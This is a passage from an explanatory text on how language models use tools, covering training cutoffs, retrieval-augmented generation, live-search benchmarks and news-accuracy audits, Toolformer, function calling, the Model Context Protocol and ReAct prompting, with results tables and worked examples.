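Developers could in principle retrain the model every week, but Cheng and colleagues call the cost prohibitive and note that someone edits Wikipedia about every two seconds. Training an existing model on new text is cheaper but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the new data damage knowledge or abilities the model already had. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating training cutoffs, gives both the cost of retraining and the risk of forgetting as reasons major updates are rare.

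In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) measured such damage. They trained models with between 135 million and 8 billion parameters (weights) on 500 to 50,000 invented facts about people, until each model recalled at least 95% of them. They then ran HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Scores fell, especially for small models with many facts to learn, and even the larger models lost some ability beyond about 10,000 facts. When the researchers instead taught the models to look the facts up in a database, the scores hardly changed, and the models learned the lookup format in fewer than 20 training steps. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training material with the new, so the experiment may overstate the damage a careful company would do.

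Even if a weekly update did no damage, it might not teach the model who the mayor is. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recall scholarly references and found that recall depends on the model's size and on how often the topic appears in the training data, though with a good deal of scatter. For rarely mentioned topics, models made up references that followed a template. A week-old local election is almost certain to be a rarely mentioned topic, but a search tool can find the answer in a single good report.

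### How many facts fit in the weights

Houliston and colleagues also prove that a model's size limits the number of facts it can store. A fact in their setting consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of names, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attributes and $\mathcal{V}_a$ the possible values of attribute $a$. Suppose that any combination of values can occur, that the model has $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each, and that for every possible table of facts some setting of the parameters must answer every question correctly without tools. Then

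$$P \;\geq\; \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\log_2|\mathcal{V}_a| .$$

We can prove the bound by counting. There are at most $2^{bP}$ different models with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each. The number of possible tables is $\big(\prod_a |\mathcal{V}_a|\big)^{|\mathcal{N}|}$, because each person can have any combination of values. Each model gives only one set of answers, so there must be at least as many models as tables. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

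In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). Storing these four facts takes about 31 bits per person. Houliston and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models store roughly two bits per parameter in practice, which would mean about 16 parameters per person, or four per fact. The small models they trained from scratch needed about eight parameters per fact.

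The paper's second theorem shows that if a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can query a database, it needs at most eight layers and a number of parameters of order $|\mathcal{A}|^2$ to answer every such question about any table. These limits don't depend on the number of names. The proof constructs a network that recognises the attribute in the question, writes the matching start of a query, copies the name into it and, when the database replies, copies the value into the answer. The theorem assumes that questions have a fixed format, the text fits in the context window and the database is always right. It shows that suitable weights exist, but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

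In the experiments, models with fewer than about 1,000 facts to learn memorised the answers even though they had a database. With more facts, they learned to write queries, the number of parameters they needed levelled off, and they could use databases they had not been trained on.

A model without tools gets last week's mayoral result wrong because the election came after its training cutoff, and more parameters would not help. The winner of one election takes up only a few bits. At two bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could store about 200 billion bits, enough for the four facts about each of some six billion people. Capacity matters because people might ask about a vast number of facts, such as every council vote, bus timetable and shop price. Real facts are also related to one another, and Houliston and colleagues found that fewer parameters were enough when members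 of a family shared attributes. Looking facts up still requires storage, and somebody has to maintain and correct the database.

### From retrieval-augmented generation to live search

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to RAG, in 2020. A trained retriever picked passages from a copy of Wikipedia that seemed relevant to the question, and a generator wrote the answer with a passage in its input. One version of the system combined the passages by

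$$p(y \mid q) \approx \sum_{d} p(d \mid q)\, p(y \mid q, d),$$

with the sum running over the few best passages. The second factor is the conditional prediction from the mayor example. When the researchers replaced a 2016 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, the system's answers about who held political office changed accordingly, without any retraining.

That system retrieved passages for every question, whether or not it needed them. WebGPT, which OpenAI published in 2021, let the model make more of the decisions. It gave a version of the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which the model could use to search, follow links and quote passages before writing an answer with references. OpenAI trained the model on demonstrations by people who used the same browser, and on people's preferences between answers. In Anthropic's terms, the 2020 system was a workflow and WebGPT was close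 to an agent.

Researchers then needed tests that a model could not pass from memory. FreshQA, from 2023, has 600 questions, some with answers that change over time. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) found in *LiveNewsBench* that the test has become much easier because its questions stay the same. Without internet access, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 74% of FreshQA correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly answered 47% of the 154 questions with fast-changing answers. Many of those answers change slowly or predictably, so newer models can infer them or already have them in their training data. RealTimeQA avoids the problem by taking new questions from quizzes on news websites, but each release has only about ten questions.

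### The same models with and without search

Zhang and colleagues built a test that they can renew every few months. A model takes clusters of recent news articles and writes questions that each draw on more than one article, and automatic checks remove the bad ones. For the main test set, one author checked the remaining questions by hand and kept 200 about events in November and December 2025. Each model being tested answered them once from memory and once with a simple harness that allowed up to five searches and five page visits.

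| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, but they have cutoffs too. I expect the comparison between rows to last. Qwen3 8B has only 8 billion parameters, but with search it got more than twice as many answers right as GPT-5.2 did without it.

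How well a model uses its tools also matters. Kimi K2 Thinking got the format of its search or browsing requests wrong in 44% of cases, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of the answers that models got right without search were informed guesses. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, and many leading models named the CIA, presumably because of its history of covert operations abroad. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it was a guess.

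The software around the model also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 rose from 74% to 90% when it used OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could not control how many searches those services ran, so they can only speculate about the reasons.

Suzgun and colleagues tested six commercial chatbots on even fresher news. For fourteen days in February 2026, they wrote questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, for a total of 2,100 questions with five possible answers each. In one comparison, the chatbots scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it. Random choice would give 20%, so the models could evidently infer a good deal from the options. On a separate day's questions, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average when the chatbots had to write an answer without seeing the options. The BBC is also easy for search engines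 to find, and Suzgun and colleagues expect worse results for less prominent outlets.

### Where search does not cure the problem

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. Two days after WIRED's test, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question about Maduro, and it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) points out that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in those two days, so stale training data cannot be the whole explanation. Searching costs money and takes time, so chatbot companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need a search. Perplexity, an AI search company whose product also denied the capture, told WIRED that its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and sent it to a weaker model.

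WIRED called ChatGPT's answer expected behaviour for a model with an old cutoff. CJR called it a product defect, because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will search when a question requires it. WIRED was right about the model, but CJR has the better argument about the product. Always searching, as the 2020 system did, would prevent this error but make answers slower and more expensive. Deciding whether to search is harder when a question doesn't mention time. "What is the mayor's policy on parking?" depends on last week's vote as much as the original question does, and *LLMLagBench* warns that models with search may fail to recognise such cases.

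When a chatbot does search, it may find the wrong page or nothing relevant. Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of errors to these retrieval failures. When a chatbot had the right source in its context, it almost always answered correctly. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79% against 89–91% for the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often reported different details from the Hindi story.

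Other pages are wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots to write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that nearly half the guides did not name the voter's congressional district, and 22% of those that did named the wrong one. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated an error from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. For an address in Maryland, Google's AI Mode wrote that Representative Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January.

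The model can also answer wrongly after retrieving a correct page. The probability it assigns to "Petrie" depends on its weights as well as on the retrieved text, and strong associations from training can outweigh a short report. Republic World (2026) reports that in January ChatGPT cited news reports of Maduro's capture, presented them as speculative and rejected the premise of the question. This is one anecdote about a very unusual event, and the results of Suzgun and colleagues suggest that, for ordinary BBC news, such failures are much rarer than failures to find the right page.

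Training models to defer to whatever they retrieve would be a bad remedy because they would repeat more errors like the one about Burke County. They already accept too much from users. When Suzgun and colleagues slipped a false detail into their questions, models that had scored 88–96% dropped to between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A similar question about the mayor would be "By how many votes did Dunn win last week?" To answer well, the model must find the result and reject the question's premise.

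### The broadcasters' audit

The largest audit of such answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), gives a much worse impression than the multiple-choice scores. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced it with 22 member organisations in 18 countries, including the BBC. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant problems in 45% of them. In 31% of the answers the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major inaccuracies such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC study from February 2025.

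An assistant that named the right mayor but credited the wrong newspaper could fail the audit and still pass a multiple-choice test. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the audit's 45% and the scores above 90% in February 2026, though the later study also tested newer models. The audit did not test the same assistants with search turned off, so it cannot show how much search helped. The broadcasters behind it also have an interest in the result, since they are asking regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. The sourcing problems still matter, because readers need the citation to check an answer.

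The EBU said in 2025 that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. A narrower study from October 2026 tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. The study's questions and standards differ too much from the audit's for a comparison of their results to show a trend.

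### Other gaps that tools fill

The weights lack private information as well as news. A model can't learn from public training data which meeting rooms are free in a particular company, and the company might not want its calendar in the weights of a model that others use. A tool can fetch the calendar when a user with permission asks.

Exact calculation is a different sort of gap. The answer to a long multiplication can be worked out without looking anything up, but a model that predicts the digits can get one wrong where a calculator would not. In the arithmetic experiments of *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024), models that learned to call a tool did significantly better than models that answered directly. Current models are far better at mathematics, but running code is still an easy way to get a long calculation right.

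Tools also let a model change things as well as look them up, as when the agent in the earlier example booked Room 7.

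## Toolformer: how a model that only writes text calls a tool

To answer the question about the mayor, a model has to write its search request in a form that a program can recognise. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a model to write such requests in the middle of ordinary sentences:

`Petrie won 5,200 of the 8,000 votes, or [Calculator(5200 / 8000) → 0.65] 65% of the total.`

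The model writes everything up to the arrow. A program then interrupts it, does the division, inserts the result and the closing bracket, and lets the model continue. The model can then easily predict "65" because "0.65" comes just before it.

WebGPT learned to use its browser from human demonstrations. For Toolformer, Schick and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wrote only a handful of example calls for each tool. The model generated the rest of its training data by adding calls to text from web pages, and the researchers kept the calls that helped it predict the text that followed.

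### Finding useful calls

The method has three steps.

1. *Sampling.* A prompt with a few examples asks the model to add calls to a text. At each position, the researchers compute the probability that the model would open a call there. By default they keep up to five positions where it exceeds 5%, and draw up to five calls at each.
2. *Running.* A program executes every call and records the result as text.
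3. *Filtering.* A call stays only if it and its result make the following tokens easier to predict.

For the third step, let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be the text, $c$ a call at position $i$ and $r$ its result. The loss, given some extra text $z$ placed in front, is

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p(x_j \mid z, x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}).$$

Like perplexity, it is low when the model predicts the text well. The weights $w$ are proportional to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and are zero after that, so only the next five tokens count. The filter compares two losses:

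$$L_i^+ = L_i(c, r), \qquad L_i^- = \min\big(L_i(\text{no call}),\ L_i(c \text{ without } r)\big),$$

and keeps the call if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \geq \tau_f .$$

The threshold $\tau_f$ is normally 1.0, but 0.5 for the calculator and the translation tool, which yielded few calls. With invented probabilities for the sentence about Petrie, the calculation looks like this:

| Next token | Weight | Probability, no call | Probability, call without result | Probability, call with result |
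| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| % | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| of | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| total | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Loss** | | 1.58 | 1.35 | 0.43 |

Here $L_i^-$ is the smaller of 1.58 and 1.35, so $L_i^- - L_i^+ = 1.35 - 0.43 = 0.92$. The call passes the calculator's threshold of 0.5 but would fail the usual threshold of 1.0. The filter is fairly strict. If a result helps only with the first token, it has to raise that token's probability about 4.5-fold to pass at 0.5 and about 20-fold to pass at 1.0.

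Toolformer includes the loss for a call without its result so that a call gets no credit for text that its own wording makes likely. The sampling prompt contains the whole text, so the model can base a call on words that come later. For example, it could put the question "Did Petrie win?" just before the name "Petrie", which would make the name likely whatever the tool returned.

The filter measures whether a result helps prediction, which doesn't always match whether it is useful. In one of the paper's examples, a Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" returned the chart history of a pop song and still scored 0.92. A sensible calendar call before the words "Easter Egg Hunt" scored only 0.33. Schick and colleagues suggest that a few bad calls in the training data may help by teaching the model not to rely on every result.

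### Fine-tuning and the five tools

The researchers put the surviving calls and their results back into the ordinary web texts they came from. They then trained the model, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-J, further on the resulting texts with the usual next-token objective. Adding the calls did not measurably harm the model's general ability to predict text.

| Tool | What it returns | Training examples |
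| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | A short answer from Atlas, another language model that retrieves documents | 18,526 |
| Wikipedia search | Short passages | 60,974 |
| Calendar | Today's date | 20,587 |
| Calculator | The result of basic arithmetic, to two decimal places | 3,680 |
| Translation | An English version of a phrase | 3,156 |

The method wastes a lot of text. More than a million documents gave only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

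### Results against a larger model

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, and with Toolformer itself when it could not call tools. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
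| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Facts that change over time (TempLAMA) | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

The comparison with GPT-3 slightly favors Toolformer because GPT-3 had no tools. On T-REx, Toolformer sent 98.1% of the questions to Atlas, so much of its score there is due to Atlas. The first two columns are a better test because only the tool calls differ. They show large gains in arithmetic and dates and a small one on TriviaQA, where the researchers disabled Atlas and left the model with a simple Wikipedia search.

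Toolformer improved on both time-sensitive tests, Dateset and TempLAMA, but mostly through different tools. Dateset has questions such as "What day of the week was it 30 days ago?", which require today's date. Toolformer used the calendar for 54.8% of them, and the calendar accounts for the whole gain. TempLAMA has questions such as which team a footballer plays for. Toolformer used the calendar for only 0.2% of these, and its small gain came mostly from the question-answering and search tools.

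The best approach to TempLAMA would be to look up the date and then ask a question that includes it, but Toolformer could not do this. The researchers allowed only one call per text, to prevent endless calling. They had also sampled each training call independently, so the training data had no examples of one call using the result of another. Toolformer also could not rephrase a failed search or look through more results. It therefore uses a tool but has no loop, like the chatbot with one search in the earlier comparison of definitions.

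Toolformer had some ability to call tools when they were needed. When it started a call only if that was the most likely next token, it called a tool for 40.3% of the T-REx questions. It answered 44.3% of the others correctly, compared with 34.9% of the full set without tools, so the questions it answered without a tool were mostly ones it found easier. For the main results, Schick and colleagues made it start a call whenever that was among the ten most likely next tokens. This raised the overall score from 47.8% to 53.5%, but the model then called a tool for almost every question. Whether it called a tool also depended heavily on the wording of the input, and it didn't take into account how much computation a call required.

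### A tool call in a current system

Toolformer learned its five tools in training. Current models learn a general format for calls, and the developer describes the particular tools in the model's context, so the developer can add a tool the model has never seen. Developers call this tool use or function calling. Here are the steps for the question about the mayor, in a slightly simplified version of the format in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*.

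First, the harness puts a description of each tool into the context, along with the user's question and today's date:

```json
{"name": "search_news",
 "description": "Search recent news reports.",
 "input_schema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "query": {"type": "string"},
     "since": {"type": "string",
               "description": "Earliest date, YYYY-MM-DD"}},
   "required": ["query"]}}
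```

The model then writes a structured call, in a data format called JSON, and stops:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_1", "name": "search_news",
 "input": {"query": "mayor election result", "since": "2026-11-24"}}
```

So far nothing has happened outside the model. The harness reads the call and checks that the tool exists, that the required query is there and that its rules permit the search. Only then does it run the search, and it adds what comes back to the context as new text:

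```json
{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call_1",
 "content": "25 Nov 2026: Petrie defeats Dunn in mayoral election"}
```

Finally, the harness runs the model again on the longer text. The model writes that Petrie won and requests no further call, so the harness shows the answer to the user.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own". It only proposes a call, which the harness can run, change, block or check with the user first. The model receives the tool's description and the result, but not the code that connects them.

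The code may run in the developer's program or on the model provider's servers. With Anthropic's web search, software on Anthropic's servers runs the same exchange. The developer sends one request and gets back a finished answer, so the model can appear to have searched by itself.

If a call fails, the harness can return the error as text too, such as "Error: Missing required 'location' parameter". According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will correct an invalid call and retry two or three times before apologising to the user.

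### The Model Context Protocol

Each application once needed its own adapter for every tool it offered. Ten applications and 100 tools could require 1,000 adapters. With a shared format, each application and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 110. Anthropic introduced such a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. It later gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*.

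*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how MCP works. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as access to a company's calendar. The application that contains the model connects to the server and asks for a list of its tools, and the harness copies their descriptions into the context. When the model writes a call, the application forwards it to the server and returns the result. As before, the model only writes text. MCP standardises the connection but not the meaning of a tool, so the model still has to infer from the description what "since" refers to.

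The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, in which a server kept track of earlier requests from the same client. Each request now carries everything the server needs. If a tool's work spans several calls, the tool can return an identifier, which the model copies into its next call. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the developers found this more reliable than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier.

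At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues supported MCP, though companies often promoted their own connectors instead of it. According to the Index's website, 12 of the 13 business platforms supported it. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software libraries close to half a billion times a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads grew fourfold during the year and that Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers.

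Download counts are a loose measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Server counts can also mislead. Li and colleagues put the public registry at around 10,000 servers, but *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that most published servers "cannot simply be launched and talked to". Support from well-known products is probably the best evidence that MCP has become the usual standard.

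### The cost of many tools

MCP makes it easy to connect more tools than a model can handle well. Each tool's description takes up space in the context window, whether or not the model uses the tool. In Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. At the payment company PayPal, the tool descriptions total 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token window, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026). Storing intermediate calculations reduces the computation needed for the repeated text, but the descriptions still take up the same space.

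Li and colleagues measured the effects using tools for managing Alibaba's cloud services. With 120 tools, one model took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and write the call. As the number of tools grew, models more often chose the wrong tool or wrote faulty calls, and the share of cases in which they made no call rose from 8% to 19%.

One remedy is to start the model with a single tool that searches for others. The model describes what it needs and receives the few descriptions that match. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the text loaded at the start from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In Anthropic's internal tests, accuracy with large sets of tools rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic sells this feature and chose the tests, but Li and colleagues also report better tool selection when their system passes on a short list. Newer models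 haven't removed the need for tool search. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still warns that selection gets worse beyond 30 to 50 tools.

### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

When very small models fail to call a tool correctly, the format is usually the problem. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) examined 658 failures by models with fewer than two billion parameters. In 89.4% of them, the evaluator could not recover valid JSON from the output. The evaluator recorded only the first error in each call, so some of these calls may also have had wrong values. One model handled calculations, tasks and emails perfectly but failed all 20 weather requests because of formatting errors.

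A harness can easily catch broken JSON, and some systems prevent it by restricting the model to tokens that fit the tool's schema. Wrong values are harder to catch. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates tool-use scenarios from the tools' specifications, chose the right tool in 77% of cases but got every argument right in only 42%. Most of the errors were in the values, while the parameter names and types were usually correct. If the model had written "2025-11-24" in the search for the mayor, the call would have passed every format check and could have returned news from the wrong year.

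Models also guess missing information. If a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, a Claude model may request the weather in New York, though Anthropic's documentation describes its Opus models as much more likely to ask for the location. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a study that found the same tendency in other models and attributed it to next-token training. A model trained this way is likely to write a plausible city, even if the user lives somewhere else. Sample calls can help with less obvious conventions, such as how to write a date. When Anthropic added them to its tool descriptions, accuracy on complex arguments rose from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

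*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 36 real MCP servers. Each task offered 6 to 37 tools and required two to eight of them, but the request never named the tools. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks. By October 2026, the top score on LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas* page was 89.2, a figure from Meta's own documentation.

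Bandi and colleagues used an automatic procedure to assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures, and attributed 36.7% to tool calls:

| Fault | Share of all failures |
| --- | --- |
| Made no call | 10.5% |
| Did not recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Wrote faulty arguments | 6.9% |

Since the models failed about a third of the tasks on average, faults in tool calls caused roughly one run in eight to fail. The models differed widely. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no call in 40.1% of its failures, although the tasks required outside information. For Claude Opus 4.7, choosing the wrong tool was the main cause of failure in only about four tasks per thousand, and faulty arguments were the main cause in about 25 per thousand.

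These figures are approximate, because automatic graders make mistakes. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* cites an examination of four families of tool-calling tests in which the graders disagreed with people in 18.5% of cases. Still, 63.3% is a large share for failures unrelated to the calls themselves. In those runs the models misunderstood the task, combined correct results wrongly or, most often, stopped before gathering everything they needed.

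## ReAct: alternating reasoning, action and observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model write a thought, then an action, read the observation that came back, and repeat until it could answer. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The model could use one result to decide what to look up next, which Toolformer, from the following year, could not do because it allowed only one call per text. ReAct needed no extra training. The researchers put a few worked examples of the format in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

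### Thoughts as actions

ReAct enlarges the agent's set of actions from $\mathcal{A}$, which contains things like searches, to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all texts. A thought is an action from $\mathcal{L}$. It changes nothing in the environment and brings no observation, but it joins the history and so affects what the model writes afterwards. If $z_t$ is the thought and the other symbols are as before, one turn is

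$$z_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid g, h_t), \qquad a_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid g, h_t, z_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\ z_t,\ a_t,\ o_{t+1}).$$

The thought has to come before the action because a model generates text in order, and a thought written afterward could explain the action but not influence it. *GPTNT* (2026), a test in which agents cooperate in a bomb-disposal video game, still uses a version of the ReAct format and requires this order.

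In pseudocode, the loop is short:

```
context = worked examples + question
repeat up to 7 times:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = environment(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
return "no answer"
```

The harness has to stop the model at the end of the action line. Otherwise the model would generate the observation itself.

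For factual questions, the model had three actions. `search` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `lookup` finds the next sentence on that page that contains a given phrase, and `finish` gives the answer. Here is a shortened trace for a question about a character in *The Simpsons*:

| Line | Written by | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | User | Allie Goertz wrote a song about Milhouse. Whom did Matt Groening name Milhouse after? |
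| Thought 1 | Model | I only need to find out where Milhouse's name comes from. |
| Action 1 | Model | `search[Milhouse]` |
| Observation 1 | Environment | Milhouse Mussolini Van Houten is a recurring character in *The Simpsons*... |
| Thought 2 | Model | This doesn't explain the name. Maybe I can look up "named after". |
| Action 2 | Model | `lookup[named after]` |
| Observation 2 | Environment | The name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
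| Thought 3 | Model | So the answer is Richard Nixon. |
| Action 3 | Model | `finish[Richard Nixon]` |

This is one of the six worked examples in the prompt, so a person wrote the lines that the model would write in a real run. That person left the singer, who is irrelevant, out of the first thought and wrote in the second that the search did not answer the question.

### Four experiments

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on two factual datasets and two interactive tasks. HotpotQA has questions that require at least two Wikipedia passages. FEVER has claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as finding a pan, cleaning it and putting it away. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy one that meets a customer's description.

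The main baselines used the same worked examples with parts removed. The reasoning-only version, known as chain of thought, kept the thoughts but had no access to Wikipedia. The action-only version kept the actions and observations. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Reasoning only | Actions only | ReAct | Another baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 28.7 (direct answer) |
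| FEVER | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.1 (direct answer) |
| ALFWorld | – | 45 | 71 | 37 (trained on expert play) |
| WebShop | – | 30.1 | 40.0 | 29.1 (trained on human shopping) |

The ALFWorld figures are the best results from six prompts each for ReAct and the action-only version, and from eight runs for the trained system. ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst prompt scored 48%, still higher than the best action-only prompt. The trained system had learned from about 100,000 expert games for each type of task, while ReAct had two examples in its prompt.

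On HotpotQA, ReAct scored lower than both reasoning alone and answering directly. Systems trained specifically for HotpotQA and FEVER scored much higher, at 67.5% and 89.5% respectively. Expert human shoppers reached 59.6% on WebShop. When Yao and colleagues tested smaller models, with 8 or 62 billion parameters, ReAct was also the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After they trained those models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best of the four.

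To find out why runs failed, the researchers read 200 HotpotQA runs, half from ReAct and half from the reasoning-only version, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Cause of failure | Reasoning only | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning, including repetition | 16% | 47% |
| Search returned nothing useful | – | 23% |
| Correct answer, worded differently from the key | 28% | 29% |

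When the model reasoned without sources, it made things up, and even among its correct answers, 14% relied on invented material, compared with 6% for ReAct. ReAct typically failed by getting stuck. After an unhelpful search, it often failed to produce a better query, and sometimes it kept repeating the same thought and action.

Since the two methods failed differently, combining them helped. One version ran ReAct first and, if it had no answer after the allowed steps, took a majority vote among 21 reasoning-only answers. It scored 35.1% on HotpotQA, the best prompting result on that benchmark. Another version took the vote first and ran ReAct if no answer won half the votes. It had the best prompting result on FEVER, 64.6%.

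### The model as a reasoning core

In traditional AI planning, an engineer writes a formal description of every action, including the conditions it requires and its effects, and a search algorithm finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. ReAct had no such description of the household in ALFWorld. The model supplied both the knowledge that pans are usually in the kitchen and the decision to look there. Later surveys build their accounts of agents on this idea. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, calls language models the "policy cores" of modern agents, and Guo and colleagues call them "cognitive engines". On this view, one general model replaces the planners that engineers used to build for each domain.

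How much the model replaces depends on how the agent plans. Suppose the agent has to book a meeting room again.

- *One step at a time.* This is ReAct. The agent requests Room 5, reads the refusal and only then considers Room 7. It adapts easily but may take a step that blocks a later one.
- *A plan first.* The model writes all the steps before any of them runs. Xu describes systems in which a separate executor carries out the plan with stricter permissions, and a person can approve risky steps in advance. The refusal of Room 5 would force the agent to plan again.
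- *Search over several plans.* The model proposes alternatives, rates them and develops the promising ones, as in the method called Tree of Thoughts. According to *Planning with Transformers* (2026), methods that query a model at every step of a search become too slow and expensive on large problems. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a single agent keeps its search in files that list open states, visited states, dead ends and candidate answers.
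- *An external planner.* The model translates the request into a formal language, and a conventional planning program finds the steps. The plan is then correct for the problem as translated. If the translation leaves out the number of seats, the program may return a valid plan for the wrong room.

Only the last of these keeps the traditional planner. In the first two, the model has to plan by itself, so they depend most on the claim that it can plan.

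### How much came from the examples

ReAct's results on ALFWorld seemed to support that claim, but the worked examples in the prompt always came from the same type of task as the test. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) varied the examples and measured the effect. The figures are again percentages of games solved.

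| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts with no relevant content | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

In the last row, performance collapsed in every model, even though the household and most of the commands were the same. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models mostly copied the pattern of a similar example, and that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions explains ReAct's success.

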